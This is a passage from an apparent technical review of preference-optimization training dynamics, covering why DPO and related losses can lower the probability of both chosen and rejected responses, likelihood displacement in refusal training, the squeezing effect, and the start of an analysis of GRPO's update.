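The gap is also no longer guaranteed to grow when the pushes are unequal. In the example with squared norms of 4 and 9, the gap changes in proportion to 4 × d_l − d_w, so it shrinks if d_w is more than four times d_l.

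#### Adding a likelihood term

Several losses, including Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), add a term that rewards a high log-probability for the chosen response, as in supervised fine-tuning. CPO drops the reference model from the DPO loss and subtracts lambda times the chosen log-probability. This adds lambda to d_w and does not change d_l.

The effect on the ratio can be large. With beta = 0.1, lambda = 1 and equal log-probabilities, d_w is 1.05 and d_l is 0.05, a ratio of 21. Applied to the pair with squared norms of 4 and 9, these pushes raise the chosen log-probability by 3.95 and the rejected one by 4.80, in multiples of the learning rate. The chosen response no longer falls, but the rejected one now rises faster than it does. As the margin grows, d_l shrinks towards zero and the ratio increases further. (DPO-Positive, a loss covered later, applies such a term only while the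 chosen response is below its reference probability.)

#### Dividing by length

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) scores each response by its average log-probability per token, so its ratio d_w/d_l is the rejected response's length divided by the chosen one's. If gradient norms grow in proportion to length, this ratio is exactly the centre of the range. Yuan and colleagues conclude that length normalization helps most when one response is much longer than the other.

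Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 150, the gradients of their log-probabilities have a cosine similarity of 0.85, and the gradient norms are proportional to length. The chosen response then becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if the ratio of the loss's weight on the chosen gradient to its weight on the rejected gradient is between about 1.28 and 1.76. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low, so both responses become less likely. SimPO's ratio of 1.5 is within the range, so the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

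However, gradient norms may grow more slowly than length. If the tokens' gradients were unrelated, the norm would grow with the square root of the length, and the range would be 1.04 to 1.44. SimPO's ratio would then be too high, and the probabilities of both responses would rise. Length normalization corrects for length only to the extent that length determines the gradient norm, and it does not correct for one response's tokens being less probable than the other's.

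### Why the gradients overlap

Yuan and colleagues look for the source of the overlap in simplified models. They start with responses of a single token and a model in which only the last layer can change. That layer multiplies the hidden state h, the vector that the network computes from the preceding text, by a separate set of weights for each vocabulary token to get the token's logit. If the model gives equal probability to M tokens, including the chosen and rejected ones, then

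a·b = −‖h‖²/M, and ‖a‖² = ‖b‖² = ‖h‖² × (M − 1)/M.

The inner product is negative, so each push helps the other, and the chosen token rises while the rejected one falls.

The same conclusion holds when the starting probabilities are unequal, because the weights for all the other tokens cancel in the difference a − b. The step therefore raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's logit and leaves the others unchanged. The chosen token becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, however large the step.

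#### Responses that share a beginning

Now suppose the responses have several tokens and differ only in the last one, which behaves as before. The gradients of the earlier tokens are identical in the two responses, so they cancel in a − b. The step can still change the probabilities of those tokens because they depend on the same last layer.

Let S be the total change this causes in the log-probability of the shared tokens. If the model again gives M tokens equal probability at the last position, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by S + ‖h‖² and that of the rejected one by S − ‖h‖², both in multiples of C. Both rise if S is greater than ‖h‖², and both fall if S is less than −‖h‖². Yuan and colleagues expect the two responses to move together more often when their shared beginning is long, because S then sums over more tokens.

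#### Responses that differ in the middle

The result most relevant to likelihood displacement concerns responses that differ in one middle token. Here, Yuan and colleagues treat the logits at each position as the adjustable parameters. After one DPO step, the chosen response changes as follows, again in multiples of C:

- Tokens before the difference don't change.
- The differing token's log-probability rises by 1 plus the rejected token's probability minus the chosen token's. (The paper's main text has the last two terms the wrong way round, but its appendix has them right.)
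- Tokens after the difference become less likely, provided that the model finds each of them more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one, and every alternative less likely.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has just two tokens. At each position after the difference, the shared token has a probability of 0.6 in the chosen response and 0.3 in the rejected one. Its log-probability then falls by 0.24 in the chosen response and by 0.42 in the rejected one. If the two differing tokens started with equal probabilities, the log-probability of the chosen one rises by 1. The total log-probability of the chosen response therefore rises by 0.04 if four shared tokens follow the difference, but falls by 0.20 if five do.

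The cause is again a difference in gradient length. At each shared position, both gradients point towards the same token, but the model assigns that token a lower probability after the wrong word, so the rejected response's gradient is longer. If the token were instead less probable in the chosen response, both responses would gain probability at these positions.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the logits after the point where the responses differ are the same adjustable numbers in both responses, even though the preceding text differs. If the logits were entirely separate, the chosen response's tokens would become more likely. If a fraction k of each adjustment in one response carries over to the other, the chosen response's token changes by 0.32 − 0.56k, which is negative only if k is above 0.57. A real network shares its parameters across contexts, but k has to be measured.

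#### Edit distance

These results extend an earlier finding. According to Yuan and colleagues, *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) found that DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses when pairs had a small edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. The result for a middle token uses the same assumption about later tokens as *Smaug*, but separates the changes before, at and after the point where the responses differ.

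Other researchers recommend pairs of similar responses. *DCRM* (2025) proposes rating each preference pair by the gap between the two responses' rewards relative to the distance between the responses, which it measures by edit distance and by the difference in log-probability under the reference model. A pair scores well if the responses differ greatly in quality but little otherwise, because most of what distinguishes them is then worth learning. This is compatible with the finding in *Smaug*, since training on a close pair can teach the model the right distinction and still lower the probability of the chosen response.

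The effect of later shared tokens may depend on the data. *Projected Distillation* (2026), which trains models on correct solutions close to their own attempts, finds that the edited tokens account for 94% to 95% of the likelihood shift over whole solutions. Tokens before the first edit cancel exactly, as in the theory, and shared tokens after an edit account for the remaining 5% to 6%. The method isn't DPO, but the result suggests that the effect of these later tokens can be modest.

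Shared wording can't be the only reason the gradients overlap. Two summaries of the same post usually have different wording, yet their gradients had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Yuan and colleagues had not fine-tuned these models on summaries first, so both gradients probably contained a large common part that raised the probability of all summaries of this kind. *ECHO* (2026) notes that other work traces displacement to the similarity of the responses' hidden embeddings.

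### A test with sentiment labels

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of shared tokens on GPT-2 small. Each prompt was a short social media post. The chosen response named its true sentiment, and the rejected response named the opposite. They first fine-tuned the model on the task, then trained it with DPO, using four response formats.

| Format | Response for a positive post | Chosen log-probability during DPO |
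|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | Rose |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | Fell |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Used to compare individual tokens |

The order matches the theory, as does the cosine similarity between the gradients. The similarity soon turned negative for single tokens but stayed positive for the other two formats, and it was higher for the long suffix. In the format with both a prefix and a suffix, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the gradients for identical words were strongly aligned, some with a cosine similarity close to 1.

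The experiment doesn't confirm the condition itself. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients in both suffix formats met the condition for the chosen response's probability to rise, yet it fell. The cosine similarity was about 0.4 or lower, so under the condition, both probabilities should have fallen only if the rejected response's gradient was at least 2.5 times as long as the chosen one's. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose here.

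Interference between pairs is another plausible explanation. Every prompt in this data set has the same two possible answers, and the chosen answer for a positive post is the rejected answer for a negative one. Each update therefore directly opposes the updates for about half of the other prompts, an effect the single-pair condition does not account for.

The formats are also in some doubt. The conference version by Yuan and colleagues lists only three, and both of its suffix formats begin with "It has a". The plotted runs may therefore have included a shared beginning as well as a shared ending. If so, they don't isolate the effect of tokens after the difference.

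### Summarization runs on larger models

Yuan and colleagues ran their main experiments on TL;DR, a data set of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They started with instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and trained only a small set of added weights, leaving the original ones fixed. Training took one pass through the data, with beta at 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 16 pairs per batch. They tracked the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries in held-out data.

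Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses rose overall with Mistral 7B, mostly towards the end of training, and fell with Llama 3 8B. In each run, the margin grew while the two log-probabilities rose and fell together from step to step. The paper later says that both tend to fall under DPO on this data set, which doesn't fit the description of the Mistral run. The joint rise is therefore best treated as a late trend in a single run.

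The results with other losses mostly fit the general condition. With four losses that add a likelihood term, including CPO, the log-probability of the chosen response rose consistently. With SimPO, the average log-probabilities of both responses fell despite its length normalization.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. It pulls the chosen log-probability towards a large positive constant and the rejected one towards the corresponding negative constant. This makes d_w/d_l, the ratio of the weight on the chosen gradient to the weight on the rejected one, slightly greater than 1. If the constant were 1,000 and both log-probabilities were −150, the ratio would be 1,150/850, or 1.35. This correction is much milder than a likelihood term usually makes, and it suits pairs in which the rejected response has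 a somewhat larger gradient.

### How common each outcome is

Published experiments with DPO report joint falls much more often than joint rises. The joint fall that Mouiche and Bahi measured in Pythia-410M is typical. They also trained the model with IPO (identity preference optimization), which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses' log-ratios. With IPO, the chosen log-probability fell by 0.95, less than a tenth as much as under DPO. The gap grew by 8.48, so the rejected log-probability must have fallen by about 9.4.

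The probabilities of both responses can keep falling together for a very long time. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports on GPT-2 Medium, trained with DPO on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives average log-probabilities for those pairs.

| Passes through the data | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
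| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The model had far more parameters than it needed to fit 100 pairs, and it trained on the chosen responses a thousand times, yet their average log-probability fell by 61. Unlike in the one-parameter example, lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

In the broadest recent comparison, Chen, Wu and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities and estimated the disentanglement band during training, using models spanning four sizes and three families.

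| Model | Loss | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | DPO, IPO | Both fall |
| Pythia-410M | CPO | Both rise |
| Pythia-410M | SimPO | Mixed |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO, IPO, SimPO | Both fall over long stretches |
| Pythia-2.8B | CPO | Both can rise |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | Chosen drifts down gradually |

When both log-probabilities fell, d_w/d_l had usually dropped below the range, and when both rose, it had usually reached or exceeded the top of the range. This supports the general condition better than the GPT-2 experiment does, although the evidence comes from matching plotted curves, not from counting correct predictions.

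The strength of the effect depends on more than model size. It was more pronounced in Pythia-2.8B than in Pythia-410M, but milder in Qwen2.5-7B than in Mistral 7B, which is about the same size. Yuan and colleagues found similar trends in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. None of these experiments used a model larger than 9 billion parameters, so they don't establish how common the effect is in the largest models.

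They also do not count the pairs in which the rejected response becomes more probable. They report averages, which can fall even when the probability rises in many pairs. A developer who wants to stop a model from producing particular harmful responses would need the figures for individual pairs. For plain DPO, the available evidence suggests that the probabilities of both responses can rise together, but that this is unusual as an overall trend. It is more likely when a loss includes a strong likelihood term.

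### Whether separating the two responses helps

To address this condition, Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its norm before subtracting. To first order, the chosen log-probability then changes in proportion to ‖a‖ × (1 − cosine similarity) and the rejected one in proportion to −‖b‖ × (1 − cosine similarity). For squared norms of 9 and 4 and an inner product of 5, these expressions equal +0.50 and −0.33. They also suggest training only on the tokens that distinguish the responses, but they don't test either method.

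Chen, Wu and colleagues developed and tested a similar fix, called reward calibration. It leaves the value of the loss unchanged but rescales the two pushes so that their ratio is close to ‖b‖/‖a‖. To save time, it estimates the norms from the parameters nearest the output and smooths the estimates over many steps. With calibration, the chosen log-probability more often held steady or rose while the rejected one fell.

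The table shows average scores on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, four for Pythia-2.8B and six for the other models.

| Model | Loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 |
| Pythia-2.8B | IPO | 26.70 | 28.98 |
| Pythia-2.8B | SimPO | 26.54 | 28.84 |
| Pythia-2.8B | CPO | 29.17 | 29.53 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
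| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CPO | 45.30 | 45.31 |

The gain of 12 points for DPO on Mistral 7B is probably misleading. Without calibration, the model scored near chance on two multiple-choice benchmarks, yet it did as well as the calibrated model on grade-school mathematics. A general collapse would have lowered the mathematics score too. Another loss produced exactly the same low scores on three benchmarks, which suggests a fault in the runs or the evaluation. When Chen, Wu and colleagues trained for two passes over the data instead of one, DPO scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it, compared with 36.13 before preference training.

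The results for Pythia-2.8B are more believable, with gains of about 2 points for the three losses that tended to lower the probability of both responses. Even without calibration, CPO, which tended to raise both, scored higher than those three losses. On these tests, raising the probability of the rejected response along with that of the chosen one did no visible harm. But knowledge benchmarks are weak evidence of how often a model writes the kinds of response its developers wanted to suppress.

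Chen, Wu and colleagues also compared open-ended answers, using the language model DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge. With calibration, DPO on Pythia-2.8B had a win rate of 70.56%. Calibration made almost no difference to a loss that already kept the two responses apart, which had a win rate of 51.43%. This is the clearest sign that a joint fall can make answers worse, though it comes from one small model.

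Without changing the loss, a developer can check whether the chosen response has gained or lost probability relative to the reference model. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports results for 16 DPO configurations with different learning rates, values of beta and numbers of steps. In those results, a gain in the chosen responses' probability over the reference model was a better guide to which checkpoint to keep than the margin or how often the model ranked pairs correctly.

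## Probability that moves to poor responses outside the data

A preference loss can teach a model to write responses that appear nowhere in the data and are worse than both responses in a training pair. This happens when training lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses and raises the probability of poor alternatives. In the clearest case, researchers trained a Llama model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

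### What the listed responses lose, others gain

Suppose a model answers a prompt with one of three tokens. It gives the chosen token a probability of 0.60, the rejected token 0.30 and a third token 0.10. If training lowers the first two to 0.40 and 0.05, the third must rise to 0.55. The DPO loss has fallen because the chosen token is now 8 times as likely as the rejected one, up from twice as likely. But the model's most frequent answer is now the third token, whose probability isn't part of the loss.

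Razin and colleagues coined the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls while the loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Lowering the probability of both long responses in a pair frees almost no probability for other responses, since each may have had a probability of only a few billionths of a billionth. Displacement still matters because responses share parameters, so each update also affects similar responses. When one refusal loses probability, many other refusals of the same request tend to lose it too, and together they may make up most of what the model writes.

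### One prompt and one token

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, many training examples or tokens, or the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these is necessary. Their prompts present a statement and ask whether the model would say it, with a single token as the answer. After a short supervised stage on 1,000 such prompts, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on just one prompt, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts.

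The table shows the largest average fall in the chosen token's probability between any two training steps. Spellings that differ only in capitalization or a leading space count as separate tokens.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Similar answers that gained | Different answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" | None notable |
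| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" | None notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no" | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

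The probability of the chosen token fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the chosen and rejected tokens were opposites, the lost probability went to other spellings of the chosen answer, which is harmless. When they were close in meaning, some of it went to the opposite answer. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

Results were similar for models trained without the supervised stage and for models trained with IPO instead of DPO. An 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity for one prompt, so displacement can occur without any of the causes proposed earlier, although each may make it worse.

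### Why "Yes" gains when "No" beats "Never"

Researchers call a token's weights in the last layer its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of its unembedding with the hidden state. A DPO step on one-token responses changes both the unembeddings and the hidden state. As the previous section showed, the change to the last layer always favours the chosen token. But the step also moves the hidden state in the direction

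unembedding of the chosen token − unembedding of the rejected token.

This movement changes each token's logit in proportion to the inner product of that token's unembedding with the direction. Razin and colleagues prove that this inner product determines how fast each unlisted token's log-probability rises, apart from a term that is the same for all unlisted tokens.

For example, suppose "Never", "No" and "Yes" have inner products of −2, −1 and +1 with the direction from "Never" to "No". That direction leads from emphatic denial to plain denial and then towards agreement. The table shows what happens if only the hidden state moves.

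| Distance moved | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes (unlisted) | Log-probability gap, No minus Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 | 4.8 |

The gap between the chosen and rejected tokens grows steadily, so the loss keeps falling while "Yes" takes most of the probability. In a real training step, the unembeddings also change, which counteracts this shift, and "No" loses probability only if the hidden state's movement has the larger effect.

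According to the theorem, the chosen token's probability falls faster when its unembedding has a large inner product with the rejected token's, which is typical of tokens with similar uses. It also falls faster when likely alternatives align with the difference between those two unembeddings. In all three models, this difference had a larger component perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding than along it, so the tokens that gain probability need not resemble the chosen one.

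Training on other prompts can add to the effect. If two prompts have similar hidden states, training on a preference pair from one lowers the probability of "No" on the other when "No" is the pair's rejected token. A pair that doesn't contain "No" can also lower it if the model already gives the pair's chosen token a higher probability than its rejected token on both prompts. Training on that pair then moves probability to its chosen token, even on a prompt where that token is a poor answer.

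These results assume that training can adjust each hidden state freely, but a real network computes hidden states from shared parameters. They also describe only the direction of change at one moment, not the outcome of a whole training run.

### A similarity score for whole responses

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let C be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and R the same sum for the rejected response. Then

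CHES = C·R − ‖C‖².

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's log-probability. The formula has the same form as the earlier condition on gradient inner products but uses hidden states instead of gradients, so a developer can compute the score without calculating gradients. The exact expression multiplies each inner product of hidden states by a coefficient, and the score simplifies this by setting every coefficient to one. On average, just over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and data sets that the team examined.

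To test the score, the team used it to rank pairs from *UltraFeedback*, took five subsets of 512 pairs each, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each. The higher a subset's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, without exception. That probability fell a lot in the highest-scoring subset and rose somewhat in the lowest. Edit distance, which *Smaug* had linked to displacement, did not predict these changes, and neither did the similarity of the two responses' final hidden states.

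Part of this success may come from length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive for Llama-3-8B on this data set, so longer responses have larger sums. If all the hidden states were identical and had length 1, a 100-token chosen response paired with a 150-token rejected one would have a score of 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. Swapping the lengths would give −7,500. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. Comparing the score with the plain difference in length would show how much the hidden states add.

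A second version of the score corrects for this by dividing the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second term by the square of the chosen response's length. Both pairs in the example would then score zero.

Neither version predicts which responses will gain probability. Razin and colleagues also derive a formula for this, but its coefficients can have either sign and are hard to interpret for responses in general. They needed a task in which any response is easy to classify so that they could tell benign from catastrophic displacement.

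### A refusal experiment that backfired

The researchers trained two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Both had already had some safety training. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 requests that a safe model should decline. The researchers kept 435 and used 85% of those for training. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the pair when both responses had the same label.

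Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on these pairs resembles training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and it had a similar result. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The chosen refusals became less probable, and the models began to comply with some requests for which both their original responses had been refusals.

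Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety, so the usual trade-off between the two can't explain the fall in the refusal rate. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so a quirk of the reward model is an unlikely cause. Training only on pairs of refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals. The refusal pairs are better evidence for displacement, because training on non-refusal pairs directly raises the score of a compliant answer.

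The team then compared three remedies:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised the refusal rate above its starting level.
- Training on all the pairs with an added likelihood term, like the one in CPO, prevented the fall but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.
- Replacing the models' own responses with human-labelled ones from other models, always a refusal against a non-refusal, raised the log-probability of the chosen responses and avoided the fall.

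The filter kept only 5% of the training data, or about 18 pairs from roughly 370 prompts. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again. Having less data might explain why the filtered model changed less, but not why it refused more often than it did before training.

Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores. A developer who has refusal labels could probably get similar results by keeping only these mixed pairs. The score would be more useful where no such labels exist, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves general instruction-following. They don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common, since developers have used DPO successfully on many models. They suggest that displacement explains why DPO often worsens performance in mathematics, where few responses are correct and almost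 any displaced probability goes to a wrong one.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different explanation, based only on the downward push. When a training step lowers one token's log-probability, it lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase. They call the result the squeezing effect.

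If the logits can move freely, a small step against a rejected token raises another token exactly when

other token's probability + rejected token's probability > sum of the squares of all the probabilities.

The most likely of the other tokens always meets this condition, but the rest may not, especially if the rejected token is rare or one token has most of the probability. The table shows a single step against an unlikely token and a single step against a likely one, both with a learning rate of 0.5.

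| Token | Rejected token unlikely: before | After | Rejected token likely: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest other | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.420 | 0.502 |
| Second | 0.250 | 0.227 | 0.180 | 0.191 |
| Third | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| Rejected | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.300 | 0.205 |

When the rejected token is unlikely, the most likely token gains more than nine times as much probability as the rejected one loses. The rest comes from the second and third tokens, even though they may be good answers. When the rejected token is likely, all the other tokens gain probability. The difference arises because the loss pushes down the rejected token's log-probability, so the push doesn't weaken as the token becomes less likely.

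This suggests that DPO is riskier with responses written by other models or by people, which often have low probability under the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. The chosen responses, the rejected responses and rewordings of both all lost probability during DPO. Rewordings of the chosen response lost probability more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one, but faster than the chosen response itself.

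To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, so the model's predictions became much more concentrated. The model wouldn't necessarily write these tokens in sequence, because each prediction follows the words of the chosen response and not the model's own previous choice. Concentrated predictions make repetitive text more likely, which fits earlier reports of models that repeat phrases.

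#### Making the rejected response less surprising

If squeezing is worst for unlikely responses, raising their probability before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by fine-tuning one model on both the chosen and the rejected responses and another on the chosen ones only, then giving both models the same DPO training. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the answers of the model fine-tuned on both kinds of response.

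| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training the model to imitate the rejected responses made it slightly worse before DPO but better afterward. The size of the gain differed between the two judges, but it was largest after four passes according to both. The other tracked responses also lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts.

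Another remedy is to weaken the push on responses the model already finds unlikely. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, do this for models that process images as well as text. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by

σ((average log-probability per token − floor) / temperature),

which is close to 0 for responses far below the floor and close to 1 for those far above it. With a floor of −3 and a temperature of 0.5, a rejected response averaging −5 per token would get a weight of 0.02, and one averaging −2 would get 0.88.

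With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, their method scored 74.6% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO and 71.8% for supervised fine-tuning alone. The weight may not explain the whole gain, because the method also changes the supervised stage and uses mainly rejected responses that the model wrote itself. Zhang and colleagues describe the new supervised stage as keeping rejected responses from becoming too improbable, but their formula penalizes the model when those responses are too probable. If they implemented the formula as printed, this stage does the opposite of the preparation that helped in Ren and Sutherland's experiment.

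### Whether both explanations can hold

The squeezing effect can't explain the experiments with single tokens. In the runs that trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", "No" was already the most likely token, with a probability of 0.85 in OLMo-1B. Under the squeezing effect, lowering the probability of "Never" should have raised the probability of "No", but the probability of "No" fell and that of "Yes" rose. This result is possible under the embedding account, because the gains depend on a token's direction and not on its current probability.

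Razin and colleagues also prove that squeezing can't cause displacement in the simple model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, which has one-token responses and a fixed hidden state. The upward push on the chosen token cancels the squeezing. For example, suppose the third token is the chosen one in the table's case with an unlikely rejected token. A DPO step that raises the chosen token's logit by 0.5 and lowers the rejected token's by 0.5 leaves the other logits unchanged. The chosen token's probability rises from 0.14 to 0.21, while the most likely token's falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

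This cancellation can fail with longer responses. Once the two responses have diverged, the model predicts the next rejected token from text that the chosen response doesn't contain. No upward push acts at that position, so squeezing can concentrate the prediction there, and shared parameters can spread the change to other texts. Both mechanisms can therefore operate in the same run. Squeezing shifts probability towards outputs that were already likely, while the movement of hidden states shifts it towards outputs that lie in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes act on long responses.

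*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, presented as a theorem, that whenever the chosen response loses probability in a DPO step, most of that probability goes to the model's likeliest response. This can't be true in general. When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, the other responses must gain it in total, but this doesn't determine which of them gain. The "No" and "Never" runs are counterexamples, because the chosen response was itself the likeliest one and it lost probability.

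Their experiment supports the more modest conclusion that a response outside the training data can become more likely even without displacement. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the product of 11 and 12 and sampled 500 responses. For DPO, they used five correct responses as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected, and left out the model's most probable response. The chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted response also gained probability.

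### What the downward pushes contribute

These findings don't imply that developers should remove the downward push. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes squeezing to improperly applied downward pushes, so other downward pushes may still be useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured what each half of the DPO update contributes over a whole training run.

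They first let the fully trained model answer a set of held-out prompts. Then, at earlier checkpoints, they calculated whether each half of the update moved the model towards those final answers or away from them. The calculation takes the inner product of two gradients, and its result closely matched the actual change after one step.

For prompts like those in the training data, the upward push on chosen responses accounted for most of the change in the model, and the downward push had no clear effect. For prompts from another data set, the upward push at first moved the model towards its final answers and the downward push moved it away, but later in training these effects reversed. If squeezing steadily drove the model towards one outcome, the downward push should have moved it towards its final answers throughout. This happened when Wang and colleagues trained models with downward pushes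 alone, but not in DPO.

The final answers are what the model ended up writing, so moving towards them is not necessarily an improvement. Better evidence of a benefit comes from removing each half when it pointed away from the final answers. Removing the downward push early in training lowered the model's win rate, and so did removing the upward push later. Each half seems to restrain the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the late downward pushes help DPO generalize to unfamiliar prompts better than supervised fine-tuning does. Their measurements are consistent with this but don't test it directly.

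They also tried a schedule that moves the weight gradually from the upward push to the downward one. It beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval for three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the harm from removing the downward push early, unless the schedule brings that push in almost immediately. Both results do suggest that the strength of the downward push should depend on the stage of training. (In reinforcement learning, they found a different pattern, with downward pushes opposing the final answers throughout.)

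### When the margin improves and behaviour doesn't

Most of these studies track the log-probabilities of fixed responses, which don't reliably predict what a model writes. If a chosen response loses probability to equally good rewordings, users notice nothing. A chosen response can also become much more likely and still almost never appear.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report an example of the second kind from the development of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. To teach an earlier version of the model to refuse harmful requests, they paired good refusals with the harmful answers it had given and trained it with DPO at a beta of 0.1. By the end, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly. The average margin had reached 1.03, and the average score of the chosen refusals had risen to +0.85. Yet the model refused none of the 16 harmful requests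 the team tested that were not in its training data.

The chosen responses gained probability, so this was not likelihood displacement. At a beta of 0.1, a score of +0.85 means a typical chosen refusal became about 5,000 times more likely. A typical rejected answer became about a sixth as likely. But a refusal whose log-probability rises from −60 to −51.5 is still extremely improbable.

The first few tokens matter most. Suppose the model opens with a refusal once in 10,000 attempts, and training makes that ten times more common. It will still comply 99.9% of the time. The rest of the refusal's gain in probability comes from later tokens, which the model reaches only if it has already begun to refuse. Menezes and colleagues give a similar explanation. The margin compares two complete, supplied texts, but the model's behaviour depends on how it starts a response of its own.

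Sixteen requests are too few to rule out a refusal rate of up to about 20%, but even that would be far below the rate one would expect from near-perfect training accuracy. The team eventually trained the next version of the model with supervised fine-tuning on examples of refusals, and it refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests.

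## Reinforcement learning that scores answers against their group

GRPO trains a model on answers it has just generated, so it needs no fixed preference pairs. When rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, its update still contrasts answers, raising the probability of the correct ones in a group and lowering that of the incorrect ones. Every token is assigned its answer's advantage, so GRPO also lowers the probability of sound steps in a failed answer. If a correct and an incorrect answer share an identical opening, the opposing updates to it add up to a fair estimate of the opening's value. Opposing updates can do more harm after the answers diverge, but the evidence for that is mixed.

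### The update for right-or-wrong rewards

For each question, the model writes G answers, and an automatic check gives each a reward of 1 or 0. If a fraction p of them are correct, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the advantages are

correct answer: √((1 − p)/p)

incorrect answer: −√(p/(1 − p)).

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, prove a lemma that GRPO then maximizes

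√((1 − p)/p) × Σ (ratios of correct answers) − √(p/(1 − p)) × Σ (ratios of incorrect answers).

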